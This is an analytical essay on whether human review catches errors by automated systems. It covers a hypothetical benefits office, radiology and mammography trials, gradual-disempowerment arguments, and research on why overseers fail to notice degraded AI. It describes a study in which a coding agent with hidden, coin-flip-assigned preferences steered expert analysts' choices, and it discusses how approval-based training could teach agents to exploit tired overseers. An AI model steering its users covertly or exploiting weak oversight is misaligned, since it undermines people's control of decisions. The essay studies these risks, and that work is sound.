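When the error rate falls from 10 to 4 percent, the number of wrong decisions that reach claimants rises by half, because reviewers become less careful faster than the software improves. But this happens only if the reviewers were good at first. If they had caught only 25 percent of the first system's 1,000 errors, they would have missed 750. The better software makes only 400 errors, so it would be an improvement even if they stopped checking altogether. The warning therefore applies mainly to offices whose reviewers catch most mistakes, and many offices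 may never have had such reviewers.

Zerilli and colleagues recommend keeping most tools out of high-stakes decisions until they are significantly better than a proficient person. They make an exception for obviously fallible tools, which can be useful if they supply information that people lack, because people will keep checking them. They would also let an office divide a decision into parts, fully automate the parts a machine does almost perfectly, and give people real work on the rest.

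They admire a tool that New Zealand's public injury insurer, the Accident Compensation Corporation (ACC), planned to introduce in 2018. It could approve simple claims but not decline any, and it passed the rest to staff. The ACC accepted about 96 percent of its roughly two million claims a year, so the tool could save a lot of work without wrongly refusing anyone.

That restriction applied to one tool, and the ACC has since used AI in riskier decisions. By December 2025, according to the public broadcaster RNZ (2025), it was using AI to help identify people on long-term support who should return to work. The ACC says in Insurance Business' *ACC's use of AI for claimants draws advocate concern* that the AI identifies cases for staff to review and recommends next steps. It also told RNZ that it decides case by case who leaves the scheme, on the advice of clinical assessors. The staff who review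 these cases now face the attitude problem, which the earlier tool avoided.

### Knowing when a machine is good enough

"Better than human" and "almost perfect" are different standards, but Zerilli and colleagues tend to treat them as the same. One of their examples of software approaching the standard predicted US Supreme Court rulings with 75 percent accuracy, compared with 60 percent for legal experts. It did better than the experts but was still wrong a quarter of the time. Likewise, the office's software has an error rate of 4 percent, compared with 8 percent for its caseworkers, yet the 4 percent row is the worst in the table. A stricter standard would require a machine working alone to do better than alert people working with a machine, who let through 2 percent of claims with errors in the table's first row.

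An office can't easily establish this in advance. Even if it investigated 600 randomly chosen claims and found no mistakes, it could be only about 95 percent confident that the true error rate was below 0.5 percent. To be as confident that the rate was below 0.1 percent, it would have to investigate 3,000 claims without finding a mistake. At four hours each, those investigations would take 12,000 hours, more than two months of the office's original workload.

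Some organisations don't have the figures for a comparison. RNZ (2022) reported criticism of a different ACC project, a new system for managing injured people's cases. The politician Michael Woodhouse called it "extraordinary" that the ACC couldn't say whether the new system was doing better than the old one, because it had not set up comparable measures.

A machine can also fall back below the threshold. Suppose the office's software reaches an error rate of 0.5 percent, and the office stops reviewing claims. Parliament then changes the rule for counting income from lodgers, and the software gets 300 of the 500 affected claims wrong each month. Its error rate rises to about 3.5 percent, with no reviewer to catch the mistakes. Waymo's robotaxis could also fall below the threshold in new conditions. In 2019 Zerilli and colleagues judged that self-driving cars were nowhere near their standard.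 Waymo's crash record suggests that its cars now meet it in the cities where they operate, but that record can't show how they would do in heavy snow.

It therefore makes more sense for the office to keep testing whether it meets the threshold than to test only once. A new rule, a new group of claimants or an update from the supplier would be a reason to bring reviewers back until fresh samples look good. The office can do this only if it still has people who can review.

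### When an organisation forgets

The ACC's later history shows how slowly an organisation rebuilds such ability. From December 2019 it moved many injured people from a single case manager to teams that shared claims, using an automated tool to sort people into the different teams. It also centralised technical and clinical support. Finity Consulting's *External Review of Accident Compensation Corporation* (2025) found that rehabilitation then got worse and that the tool had sent some claims to the wrong team. The ACC is now replacing the tool and returning to individual case managers, and has recruited the equivalent of 250 full-time staff to do so. Finity Consulting reports that claims staff usually take six to twelve months to reach basic competence.

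Automation was only one cause. The reviewers also blame the pandemic, slower medical treatment, more complex claims and court decisions that widened the scheme. The reorganisation probably did at least as much damage as the sorting tool. The recovery is also incomplete. Hartwich (2026) reports in *Half a Turnaround* that the number of long-term claims had stopped growing by April 2026, but attributes this to tighter decisions and people leaving the scheme rather than to proven rehabilitation.

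The Australian insurer iCare lost knowledge more directly when it overhauled its case management in 2019–20 and laid off many staff. Finity Consulting cites an official audit that found a serious loss of institutional knowledge, which left a gap in capability when the new system did not deliver the expected results.

Six months without working software or trained staff would leave the benefits office with a backlog of up to 60,000 claims. A supplier that knew this could raise its price, and the office would have to pay. *Modeling the Coevolution of Human Skills and AI Adoption* (2026) describes how people could become dependent on AI. As they use it more, their own skills fade. This makes working without AI less attractive, so they use it even more. In some conditions the model has two stable states, low use and high use. A group that has moved to high use may stay there even after the conditions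 that caused the move have gone.

### The same error everywhere

If every benefits office in the country buys the same software, a mistake that would once have harmed claimants in one town harms claimants everywhere. Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan showed in 2021 that decision-makers can do worse overall by sharing an algorithm, even one that is better than anything each of them has alone, because their errors then coincide. *When Shippers Become Algorithms* (2026) summarises this result.

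Buying from different suppliers may help less than it seems. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that when language models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 87 percent of the time on average. A majority vote among 15 models was right on 84.3 percent of questions, while the best single model scored 90.5 percent. At least one model was right on 98.4 percent, but voting did not reliably select the correct answer. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models agreed more in their mistakes, so the protection from using several suppliers could weaken as models improve.

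*Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) disputes how bad a single shared algorithm is. It doubts, for example, that sharing one makes the same people more likely to lose out everywhere, and concludes that the remaining objections aren't decisive. This seems right for benefits in one respect, because a job applicant can try another employer, but a claimant usually has only one office to apply to, whatever software the others use. However, a country that uses the same algorithm everywhere loses a way of noticing mistakes. If one town refuses twice as many carers as its neighbours, someone may ask why, but if all the towns wrongly refuse the same kinds of carers, their figures look normal.

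### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, extend the argument to society as a whole. They think governments and economies serve people partly because people deliberately influence them by voting, striking and choosing what to buy, and partly because governments and firms need people's work, taxes and cooperation. If AI replaces most human work, governments and firms need people less, and people lose much of the bargaining power behind their deliberate influence. The paper compares this with states that rely on oil revenue and depend less on their citizens.

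This can happen without any AI system seeking power, and each step can look sensible. Companies that keep strict human oversight lose business to companies that don't. Kulveit and colleagues also describe "anticipatory disinvestment", in which people stop acquiring a skill because they expect a machine to take it over. If trainees avoid casework for this reason, the benefits office may run short of caseworkers before its software is ready. Replacing officials also removes people who might question or refuse a bad order.

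One reply is that other institutions would step in. If people lose their wages, the state could tax AI companies and share out the money. But Kulveit and colleagues point out that people would then depend on the state for their income while the state depended less on them. *How to Count AIs* (2026) is more optimistic, because people will still be able to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI. Kulveit and colleagues also expect voting to continue, but fear it will matter less once politicians rely on AI to tell them which laws to pass and how to write them.

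The disagreement is mainly about whether people keep political influence when nobody needs their work. Pensioners are some evidence that they can, since most do no paid work and politicians still compete for their votes. But pensioners live among workers who expect to retire and so have an interest in protecting pensions. A society in which hardly anyone works would be new, so the objection rests on incentives and historical analogies and can't show how likely people are to lose their influence.

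*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) defines permanent disempowerment as losing meaningful influence and permanently lacking any realistic means of restoring it. Dependence alone doesn't meet that definition. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) adds that people might keep control of the things they care about without directly controlling AI systems.

### What 1.5 million conversations show

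*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), which shares two authors with *Gradual Disempowerment*, studied what happens to individuals. It examined 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's AI assistant, from one week in December 2025. Two of the four researchers work at Anthropic. To protect privacy, the researchers had Claude models classify the conversations.

The researchers looked mainly for "disempowerment potential", meaning the risk that a conversation would distort someone's beliefs, replace their moral judgments or lead them to act against their values. The most common severe form, a risk of distorted beliefs, appeared in 0.076 percent of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Moderate or severe risks of any of these kinds appeared in roughly 8 percent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in less than 1 percent of those about software development.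 The researchers also found signs of actual harm. In 0.048 percent of conversations people seemed to have adopted false beliefs, and in 0.018 percent they had acted against their values, for example by sending a message that Claude had drafted and then regretting it.

Sharma and colleagues think their figures for actual harm are probably a lower bound, since people may regret something later without telling Claude. The classifications are also rough, because the model came within one step of human ratings more than 95 percent of the time on a scale of only four steps. In a separate sample of over 500,000 conversations that users had rated, moderate and severe risks became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. The researchers can't say why, and the kind of people who leave ratings may have changed. Users rated the risky conversations more favourably than average, so training an assistant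 only to please users might make the problem worse.

This is weak evidence about dependence in the benefits office, because the study looked at single conversations and never tested whether anyone had lost a skill. But the ratings suggest that the office shouldn't treat its caseworkers' satisfaction with a tool as proof that the tool is good for them.

### Agents and their overseers

People who use AI agents often have to approve some of the agents' steps. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that "oversight degrades the overseer", meaning that approving steps weakens the abilities it requires. People tire of approving requests and stop reading them closely. They also do less of the underlying task, so they become worse at recognising when the agent has done it badly.

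AI agents pose a danger that the automated plants Bainbridge described didn't. Developers may treat human approval as a sign that an agent did well and use it in training. If tired overseers approve whatever sounds confident and is easy to skim, training will lead agents to produce more of it, and the next overseers will find it even harder to stay critical. Mitchell and colleagues call this a potential loop. Their position paper draws on other people's research, including some early findings and personal reports, and doesn't measure the whole loop in operation.

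Their remedies include having people regularly do the task without AI, asking them to record their own view before seeing the agent's, and planting known errors to see whether they notice. Zerilli and colleagues also favour planted errors, which work by making a reliable system seem less reliable. Bainbridge thought that deliberately making a computer fail more often was a mistake, because operators would stop trusting it. The benefits office could reduce that risk by telling reviewers afterwards which refusals it had planted. It would also have to remove the planted refusals before sending any letters.

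Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. They answer that a search engine returns results for a person to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that a person has to authorise. They add that agents are improving too fast for people to adjust. The first answer is good, but the second can support either side, because an agent that improves quickly may also become so reliable that the lost skill doesn't matter.

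### When dependence is harmless

People have given up many skills to tools without much regret. Few drivers can navigate by the stars, an example Sharma and colleagues use to explain why losing a skill isn't always disempowering. They count it as disempowering only when people need the skill to see the world accurately, judge what matters to them or act on their values. People also depend on one another constantly, and few people would say a caseworker loses control of their life by calling a plumber to mend a boiler.

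Relying on a plumber is different because somebody still knows how to mend boilers, whereas software that takes over a task everywhere may leave nobody who can do it. The owner of a broken boiler also knows at once that something is wrong, because the house gets cold. Bainbridge wanted automatic systems to fail obviously so that people would notice, but a wrongly refused claim looks just like a correctly refused one. A driver whose navigation fails can stop and ask for directions, but if the software that decides claims fails, a claimant whose rent is due on Friday can't wait six months for the office to train new staff.

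The kind of skill lost also matters. The office loses little if caseworkers can no longer add up household income by hand, provided someone can still check the total. It loses much more if they can no longer recognise an unreliable wage record or a rule that harms the people it should help, because they need those skills to tell whether the software is working properly.

The office could keep some of this ability by using part of the time the software saves. If caseworkers decided 500 claims a month without the software, at half an hour each, the work would take 250 of the 3,500 hours saved. Ten caseworkers who otherwise handled hearings and appeals could decide 50 claims each. In an emergency, the ten could decide about 3,000 claims a month if each worked 150 hours, enough to deal first with people close to losing their homes.

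However, having caseworkers practice on those 500 claims would expose claimants to about 20 more mistakes a month, because the caseworkers' error rate is 8 percent and the software's is 4 percent. The office could catch many of these mistakes by running the software on the same claims afterwards and investigating every disagreement before sending a decision.

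## Does human review catch machine errors?

The error rates used so far for the benefits office are illustrative. They assume that reviewers catch 25 percent of the software's errors and wrongly change 2 percent of its correct decisions. Anyone arguing for or against human review needs measured rates, but even measured averages could mislead the office. If reviewers mostly add small errors but occasionally stop a disaster, their average results could persuade the office to remove people it badly needs.

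### People and machines together

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 comparisons from 106 experiments, reported in 74 papers published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured how well people did alone, how well an AI system did alone, and how well they did together. On average, people with AI did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations. But they did worse than whichever was better alone, the people or the AI, by 0.23 standard deviations (95 percent confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39).

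The effect of combining people with AI depended heavily on which was better at the task alone. When people were better, the combination outperformed them by 0.46 standard deviations. When the AI was better, adding a person made the results 0.54 standard deviations worse than the AI's own. An office considering dropping review because its software outperforms its caseworkers should give more weight to the 0.54 figure than to the overall average.

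One set of experiments in the review shows the contrast well because the researchers kept the interface and the AI's accuracy the same across tasks.

| Task | AI alone | People alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Identifying birds in photographs | 73% | 81% | 90% |

In the bird task, people must have corrected at least 63 percent of the AI's mistakes, because the AI was wrong 27 percent of the time and they raised accuracy by 17 percentage points. In the hotel review task, they introduced more errors than they corrected.

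In over 95 percent of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging whether to trust themselves or the AI. Someone who can barely tell a fake hotel review from a real one has little basis for deciding which of the AI's answers to reject. This is a hypothesis, but it fits the review formula.

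The experiments varied widely, so the averages can't predict results in any particular office. The averages also exclude tasks that a person or a machine could not do alone. Most of the experiments asked people to choose from a fixed set of options, as a caseworker does when granting or refusing a claim. In the smaller number that asked people to create something, such as a text or an image, people and machines together did slightly better than either alone, though that gain could be due to chance.

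Newer AI has not changed the overall pattern. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) used AI agents to find and analyse experiments on generative AI. Across 420 papers, people with AI again did better than people alone. In the 171 comparisons that also tested the AI alone, people with AI did 0.35 standard deviations worse than whichever of the two did better alone. The researchers themselves checked only small samples of the agents' work, but the result is more credible because it agrees with the earlier review, which used almost entirely different studies.

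Results were better in experiments where people and AI handled different parts of the task. Vaccaro and colleagues warn that dividing the work may not have caused the improvement, because those experiments may have differed in other ways. An experiment with radiologists shows in more detail what goes wrong when both judge the same case.

### How radiologists misread a second opinion

In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) had 227 professional radiologists assess chest X-rays from 324 past patients. The radiologists saw the X-rays alone, with an AI's predictions, with the patient's clinical history, or with both. For each possible condition, they estimated the chance that the patient had it and said whether to treat or follow up. Definitive tests don't exist for many chest conditions, so the researchers compared the answers with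 the combined judgment of five experienced chest specialists.

The AI was more accurate than 78 percent of the radiologists. Seeing its predictions moved the radiologists' estimates closer to the AI's but did not make them more accurate on average. The predictions helped when the AI was confident that a condition was absent and did harm when the AI was uncertain. Clinical history, which the AI never saw, reduced the average distance between the radiologists' estimates and the specialists' verdict by 4 percent. The radiologists therefore had something to add, but they did not combine their own judgments with the AI's well. A statistical combination of the two was more accurate than the AI alone.

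Agarwal and colleagues explain this with a model of how people update their beliefs. It uses odds, the chance that something is true divided by the chance that it is false, and takes their logarithm so that separate pieces of evidence add up:

final log-odds = b × (evidence from the AI) + d × (log-odds from the radiologist's own reading).

An ideal reasoner would set both b and d to 1 and count only what the AI's prediction adds to what they already know. The radiologists' b was about 0.26 and their d about 0.88, so they gave the AI far too little weight. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) also found, in a separate experiment, that people gave AI advice too little weight.

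This mistake alone would only have made the AI less helpful than it could have been. The harm came from mistakenly treating the AI's prediction as independent evidence when it was based on the same X-ray.

Suppose 10 percent of patients have some condition. A radiologist sees a faint shadow and puts the chance of disease at 40 percent, while the AI's estimate is 30 percent. The AI's estimate probably reflects the same shadow, so it should make the radiologist slightly less worried, if it changes anything. But a radiologist who treats it as independent compares 30 percent with the usual 10 percent and takes it as further evidence of disease. With the weights above, the radiologist's estimate rises from 40 to about 50 percent. In the experiment, radiologists did become more inclined to see disease when the AI gave middling predictions, where an ideal reasoner would have become less inclined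 to.

A caseworker could easily make the same mistake. Suppose an employer enters the same payment twice, so a claimant's recorded income looks unusually high. The caseworker notices the high income, and the software raises the claim's fraud score because of it. The caseworker then takes the score as confirmation, even though the score and the caseworker's suspicion both come from the same typing error.

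Agarwal and colleagues propose that the AI and a radiologist should not both judge every case. They used their data to calculate who should judge each one, given the AI's prediction and the cost of a radiologist's time. For most patients, the best choice was either the AI alone or a radiologist who did not see the AI's prediction. A radiologist with AI assistance was rarely the best choice. If radiologists learned to correctly combine the AI's prediction with their own evidence, many more cases would go to them with AI assistance.

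The benefits office in the earlier example could adopt a version of this. Its software got 3 percent of claims wrong for people with steady wages and 13 percent for people with irregular earnings, while caseworkers got 8 percent wrong for both. If the software decided the 9,000 steady-wage claims and caseworkers decided the 1,000 irregular-earnings claims without seeing the software's answers, they would make about 350 errors a month (270 plus 80). The software alone would make 400, and the earlier plan, in which reviewers checked its answers for the 1,000 irregular earners, would leave about 385.

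The case for having the radiologist and the AI work separately depends on the information available to each. The AI in the experiment was a 2019 image model with no access to clinical notes. If a system could also read the notes, the radiologist would have less to add, and more cases might go to the machine. At the benefits office, a caseworker can still get information that isn't in the file by phoning an employer.

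### Fewer readers for each mammogram

The calculation about X-rays was never tried on patients, but MASAI, a Swedish trial of breast cancer screening, divided the work in a similar way. Two radiologists normally read each mammogram. Researchers randomly assigned almost 106,000 women either to this standard reading or to one supported by AI. The AI gave each mammogram in the second group a risk score from 1 to 10. According to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model*, one radiologist read those scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The AI also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists.

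The trial reduced the reading workload by 44 percent. Sending every mammogram to a single radiologist would have reduced it by 50 percent, so roughly one in nine must have had a second reading. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* gives the numbers of cancers found, and *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports what happened to the women afterwards.

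| | AI-supported reading | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Cancers diagnosed between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of all these cancers that screening found | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer whom screening correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Cancers diagnosed between screenings, called interval cancers, are the best available measure of what the radiologists missed, although some grow only after a mammogram that was truly clear. There were 82 in the AI group and 93 in the other. The difference of 11 could easily be chance, although Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* describes it as "fewer missed cancer cases". The 95 percent confidence interval ran from 35 percent fewer interval cancers to 18 percent more. The researchers had decided in advance to accept the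 new method if it was no more than 20 percent worse, so it narrowly passed.

The extra cancers found at screening are also hard to interpret. Screening found about 75 more cancers in the AI group, but that group had only 11 fewer interval cancers. Some of the other extra cancers might have been found at the next screening anyway, and a few might never have made the woman ill. Finding a cancer earlier can still be valuable, but the trial doesn't show how many women lived longer because of it.

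Even on a cautious reading, this is very good evidence for reducing human work. Radiologists spent far less time and found more cancers, with no sign that they missed more. It is much better evidence than a laboratory score because the researchers followed real patients for two years.

However, a radiologist still looked at every mammogram in the trial, and that reader may have mattered a lot. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* found that an older version of one AI model gave its top score to 87.1 percent of the cancers that screening had detected. Under MASAI's rule, the remaining cancers, about one in eight, would each have been left to a single radiologist to find. The trial also both sent most mammograms to one reader and showed that reader the AI's marks, so its results don't show how much each change contributed.

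Another trial, ScreenTrustCAD, comes closer to testing the removal of human review. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reports that the AI alone found about 98 percent as many cancers as standard reading, with a confidence interval from 93 to 104 percent. This supports letting the AI work alone as long as it performs as it did in the trial, but a hospital would also want to know whether anyone would notice if its performance declined.

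### When the machine stops working

Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, tested whether human review catches machine errors in classifying heart sounds. They asked 48 physicians, including 18 final-year medical students, to classify 40 recordings as normal or abnormal, with an AI recommendation for each. The researchers told participants that the AI had been 96 percent accurate in validation, then lowered its accuracy from 90 percent on the first ten recordings to 60 percent on the next ten, 50 percent on the third ten and zero on the last ten. In the last group, the on-screen picture of the sound also did not match the recording.

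Participants' accuracy fell from 81 percent in the first group to 58 percent in the last. They were less accurate than the AI while it worked well. Once it deteriorated, they were more accurate than the AI, so they were catching some of its mistakes. But they were still less accurate than people without its advice. Only 12.5 percent mentioned afterwards that the AI had become less reliable. When the researchers asked directly whether it had changed, 37.5 percent said they had noticed a decline.

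Half of the participants had to record their own answer before seeing the AI's. This didn't help here, although Mitchell and colleagues recommend it to keep overseers of AI agents alert. In the last group of recordings, participants who answered first were right 52 percent of the time, compared with 65 percent for those who saw the AI's recommendation first. Their initial answers had not become significantly less accurate, so some of them must have given up a correct answer. Their confidence in themselves fell faster than their trust in the AI.

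Caseworkers could decide each claim independently and then compare their decision with the software's. When the two disagree, though, the caseworker may simply defer to the software. It would be safer to send the claim to a second caseworker who doesn't know which answer came from the software.

The study is small, its participants had no patient to examine, and an AI whose accuracy falls from 90 percent to zero within 40 recordings is unusual. But machines do change in use. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* tested Google's mammography system on nearly 116,000 past mammograms from Britain's National Health Service, then connected it to 12 live screening sites without letting it affect patients' care. The data at the live sites differed enough that the system's threshold for flagging a mammogram needed resetting. The researchers found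 this by monitoring the system as a whole, which makes such a change much easier to notice than relying on individual readers to sense it.

The heart-sound study doesn't contradict MASAI, which tested using fewer readers only while the AI worked as expected. But a hospital that cuts reading time should use some of the savings to monitor the AI.

### Measured rates in the review formula

The heart-sound study also provides a catch rate for the review formula. In the last group, where the AI was always wrong, participants caught 58 percent of its errors by rejecting its recommendations. *Augmenting Medical Diagnosis Decisions* (2020) cites a similar, older result. Experienced physicians failed to overrule wrong computer advice on mammograms in 33 to 48 percent of cases, so they caught 52 to 67 percent of the errors.

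A catch rate of 58 percent is more than twice the one assumed for the benefits office, but the formula also includes the share of correct outputs that people overturn. The first ten recordings give an estimate of this share. The AI was right on 90 percent of them and participants on 81.45 percent. If participants also caught 58 percent of the AI's errors there, they must have overturned about 16 percent of its correct answers. They may have caught a different share when the AI was working well, but even if they had caught none of its errors, they would have overturned nearly 10 percent of its correct answers.

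The table applies these rates to 10,000 claims. The middle row keeps the measured catch rate but uses the 2 percent assumed earlier for spoiled decisions.

| Software's error rate | Share of correct decisions spoiled | Errors without review | Errors caught | Correct decisions spoiled | Errors with review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 16% | 400 | 232 | 1,536 | 1,704 |
| 4% | 2% | 400 | 232 | 192 | 360 |
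| 40% | 16% | 4,000 | 2,320 | 960 | 2,640 |

At the measured rates, review quadruples the number of errors made by good software but cuts the errors of terrible software by a third. Review breaks even when the software is wrong about 22 percent of the time. With the lower spoiling rate, the same reviewers slightly reduce even the good software's errors. An assessment of human review therefore needs the spoiling rate as well as the catch rate.

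Caseworkers applying a written rule to benefit claims probably overturn far fewer correct decisions than medical students listening for a heart murmur, so the office shouldn't use the 16 percent figure for its own reviewers. It could measure its own rates by planting known errors and thoroughly investigating a random sample of the decisions its reviewers change. If it planted 200 errors among a year's 120,000 claims and reviewers caught 50 of them, it could be fairly confident that their catch rate was between 19 and 31 percent.

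### Rare errors

Most laboratory studies give people many errors to find in a short time, whereas real reviewers may approve hundreds of correct outputs before seeing a bad one. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a test in which paid testers caught 13.6 percent of clearly dangerous commands from an AI coding assistant, while an automated check caught 89 percent. Anthropic was testing its own product, and the testers had less to lose than programmers working on their own projects.

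MASAI shows that people can be good at finding rare things, since screening found cancer in only about 6 of every 1,000 women. But radiologists train for years to look for cancer, and the AI pointed them to suspicious areas. By contrast, a reviewer looking for a software error often doesn't know what it will look like.

Averages are also a poor guide when errors are rare but some are disastrous. When the office's original reviewers check software with a 4 percent error rate, they add a net 92 errors a month. If an average error does 500 euros of harm, the added errors do 46,000 euros of harm a month, and the reviews cost another 50,000. Judged by these averages, the office should stop the reviews.

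Suppose that about once in five years a faulty update makes the software refuse thousands of disabled claimants, causing 10 million euros of harm if nobody stops it. That averages about 167,000 euros a month. Review would be worth its 96,000 euros a month if it prevented more than 58 percent of this harm. A year-long trial would probably not include such an update, so it would show the cost of the reviewers but not this benefit.

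Whether reviewers would stop the disaster is uncertain. Only one in eight participants in the heart-sound study mentioned the AI's decline without prompting. If the office had ten reviewers, each with an independent one-in-eight chance of noticing, the chance that at least one would notice would be about 74 percent. But they wouldn't be independent, because they would all have heard the same assurances about the software's accuracy. Anyone who noticed would also have to tell a manager who was willing to listen.

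The office could detect this kind of disaster more cheaply with a program that counts refusals each day. The count would show a sudden jump among disabled claimants, and a manager could stop the letters before they went out. Schlicker and colleagues similarly suggest that hospitals and developers may be better placed than busy physicians to detect malfunctions, because they can follow results across many patients. However, counting would miss a disaster that happens to one person. If the software stops the rent money of a woman who is about to leave hospital, the totals will look normal. Someone has to read her file to catch the mistake, so the office has a good reason to keep human review for claims where a single error could do severe harm.

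### Incentives and real work

To test whether reviewers would try harder if more depended on it, Agarwal and colleagues offered some of their radiologists a $120 bonus tied to accuracy. They found no significant difference in the effect of AI assistance. More motivation does not stop someone from counting the same evidence twice. The radiologists were also about as accurate as those who had originally diagnosed the same patients in hospital, so carelessness in the experiment is unlikely to explain the results.

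Incentives at work can be stronger than a bonus, though, and they don't always reward accuracy. A caseworker can blame the software for a wrong refusal they approved, but not for a correct refusal they overturned. A target of three minutes per claim also discourages them from telephoning an employer. These pressures would lower the catch rate. A reviewer whose job depends on showing that review is useful has the opposite incentive, and might overturn too many decisions. A typical laboratory has none of these pressures, so the catch rates measured there could be too high or too low.

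Records from real work avoid this problem but have another. Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, followed nearly 400 radiologists in a hospital system as it introduced an AI tool that looks for blood clots in the lungs. Across more than 100,000 scans, the share of AI-flagged clots that the radiologists rejected fell from 30 percent at first to 12 percent by the second year. The number of scans each radiologist read per month nearly doubled, and patients' death rate did not change.

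The radiologists may have learned that the AI was usually right, or they may have had less time to question its findings. The unchanged death rate is reassuring but a crude measure, because most scans find no clot and patients die for many other reasons. Some radiologists rejected half of the AI's positive findings, while others accepted nearly all of them. If their patients were similar, at least some of them trusted the AI too much or too little, but their rates of agreement can't show which.

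## Do people who take machine advice still make the decision?

Catch rates make sense only where someone can say what counts as a mistake, and much of the work that people now share with AI has no established right answer. For example, an analyst has to choose what to measure, and a caseworker has to judge whether a claimant's hardship excuses a debt. The case for light supervision of decision support assumes that a competent person still makes these choices. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026) describes the same assumption about experts who use AI agents, which is that the agent writes the code and does the calculations while the expert makes the decisions that matter.

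Usage data from Anthropic seem to support this. With its coding agent, Claude Code, people decide what to build and the agent decides how to build it. But people remain in charge only if the agent's choices about how to build it don't determine the result.

### An agent with a coin-flip preference

Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin tested the assumption in a randomised trial (*Who's Aligned to Whom?*, 2026). Fifty practitioners of causal inference, the branch of statistics that aims to distinguish causes from coincidences, analysed data with Claude Code and recommended a policy.

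The Chinese technology outlet 新智元 describes the task in *现实版“思想钢印”！Anthropic惊悚实验曝光，86%顶尖专家关键决策被AI控制* (2026). A fictional farming cooperative offered its members an advisory service, and about 40 percent had signed up. The board would extend the service if it raised productivity by roughly 3 to 4 percent and otherwise end it, but hadn't said what it meant by productivity. The analysts therefore had to make four choices before they could estimate the service's effect. Turner names the options in *AI advice and expert judgment* (2026), and the last column shows how often analysts chose the one their agent favoured.

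| Choice | One option | The other option | Followed the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| What to measure | Crop yield per hectare | Yield per unit of operating cost | 92% |
| How to compare farms | Difference-in-differences | Levels adjustment | 82% |
| Which farms to assess | Enrolled farms | All members' farms | 81% |
| How to weight them | Every farm equally | By production | 90% |

Difference-in-differences compares how much the enrolled farms changed after joining with how much the other farms changed over the same period. Levels adjustment compares the two groups directly and corrects for recorded differences between them.

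Any of these choices could move the estimate by several percentage points, enough to cross the board's threshold. Suppose nine small farms together grow half the crop and each gains 1 percent from the service, while one large farm grows the other half and gains 9 percent. Two correct calculations then lead to opposite decisions. The average gain is 1.8 percent if every farm counts equally, so the board should end the service, but 5 percent if farms are weighted by production, so the board should extend it.

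For each analyst and each choice, a coin flip determined which option the agent would favour. The agent had hidden instructions to make the best honest case for that option, without inventing data or hiding unfavourable results, and to change its position if the data clearly contradicted it. According to Cornelißen (2026), in *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken*, none of the analysts suspected that anyone had assigned the agent's views.

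Analysts chose the agent's option 86 percent of the time. A coin flip determined which option the agent favored, so without its influence they would have chosen that option about half the time. If a share s of choices follow the agent and analysts make the rest as they would have anyway, then s + (1 − s)/2 = 0.86, and s is 0.72. Herdağdelen and colleagues also estimate the effect at 72 percentage points.

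In 38 cases, an analyst expressed a preference before the agent gave its own. Analysts switched 60 percent of the time when the agent disagreed and 6 percent of the time when it agreed. 新智元 describes one analyst who spent more than 40 minutes reading the background material and writing a detailed plan. The agent argued against two of the plan's choices, and the analyst replied, "Okay, let use you recomendation."

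### How the early choices settled the recommendation

A fifth coin flip decided whether the agent would favour extending the service or ending it. This had a weaker effect. When the agent favoured extending it, 54 percent of analysts recommended that, compared with 36 percent when the agent favoured ending it. Herdağdelen and colleagues estimate the difference at 17 points, with a p-value of 0.069, so chance could plausibly explain it. They also didn't find clear evidence that the agent led analysts to recommend a policy that contradicted the analysts' own estimates.

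The analysts could still have lost much of their control over the recommendation, because an estimate above or below the board's threshold left them little to decide. Someone who knew only the agent's preferences on the four earlier choices, which were set by coin flip, could have predicted 82 percent of the recommendations to extend or end the service, compared with 61 percent for someone who always guessed the more common recommendation. That analysis was exploratory, but it suggests that whoever controls the early stages of a decision largely controls the last stage.

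Cornelißen lists several limits of the trial. It used one task with synthetic data, and the analysts knew the methods but were new to the subject. Almost a third had at most two years' experience of analysis. The researchers registered their plan only after the first 17 participants had started. These limits seem unlikely to explain the gap between 50 and 86 percent. A more serious question is whether an ordinary agent would argue so persistently for one side. When the researchers ran an agent without assigned preferences, it picked the same five options in 91 percent of runs, so it has preferences of its own, though it might not argue for them as hard.

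### Better analysis with less of the analyst in it

The same study has some of the most favorable results for AI assistance. Eleven more analysts did the task without AI, and graders marked all the work without knowing who had used it. 新智元 reports the results.

| | With the agent | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Analysts | 50 | 11 |
| Analyses with a serious error of method or coding | 3 (6%) | 6 (55%) |
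| Median time | 65 minutes | 90 minutes |

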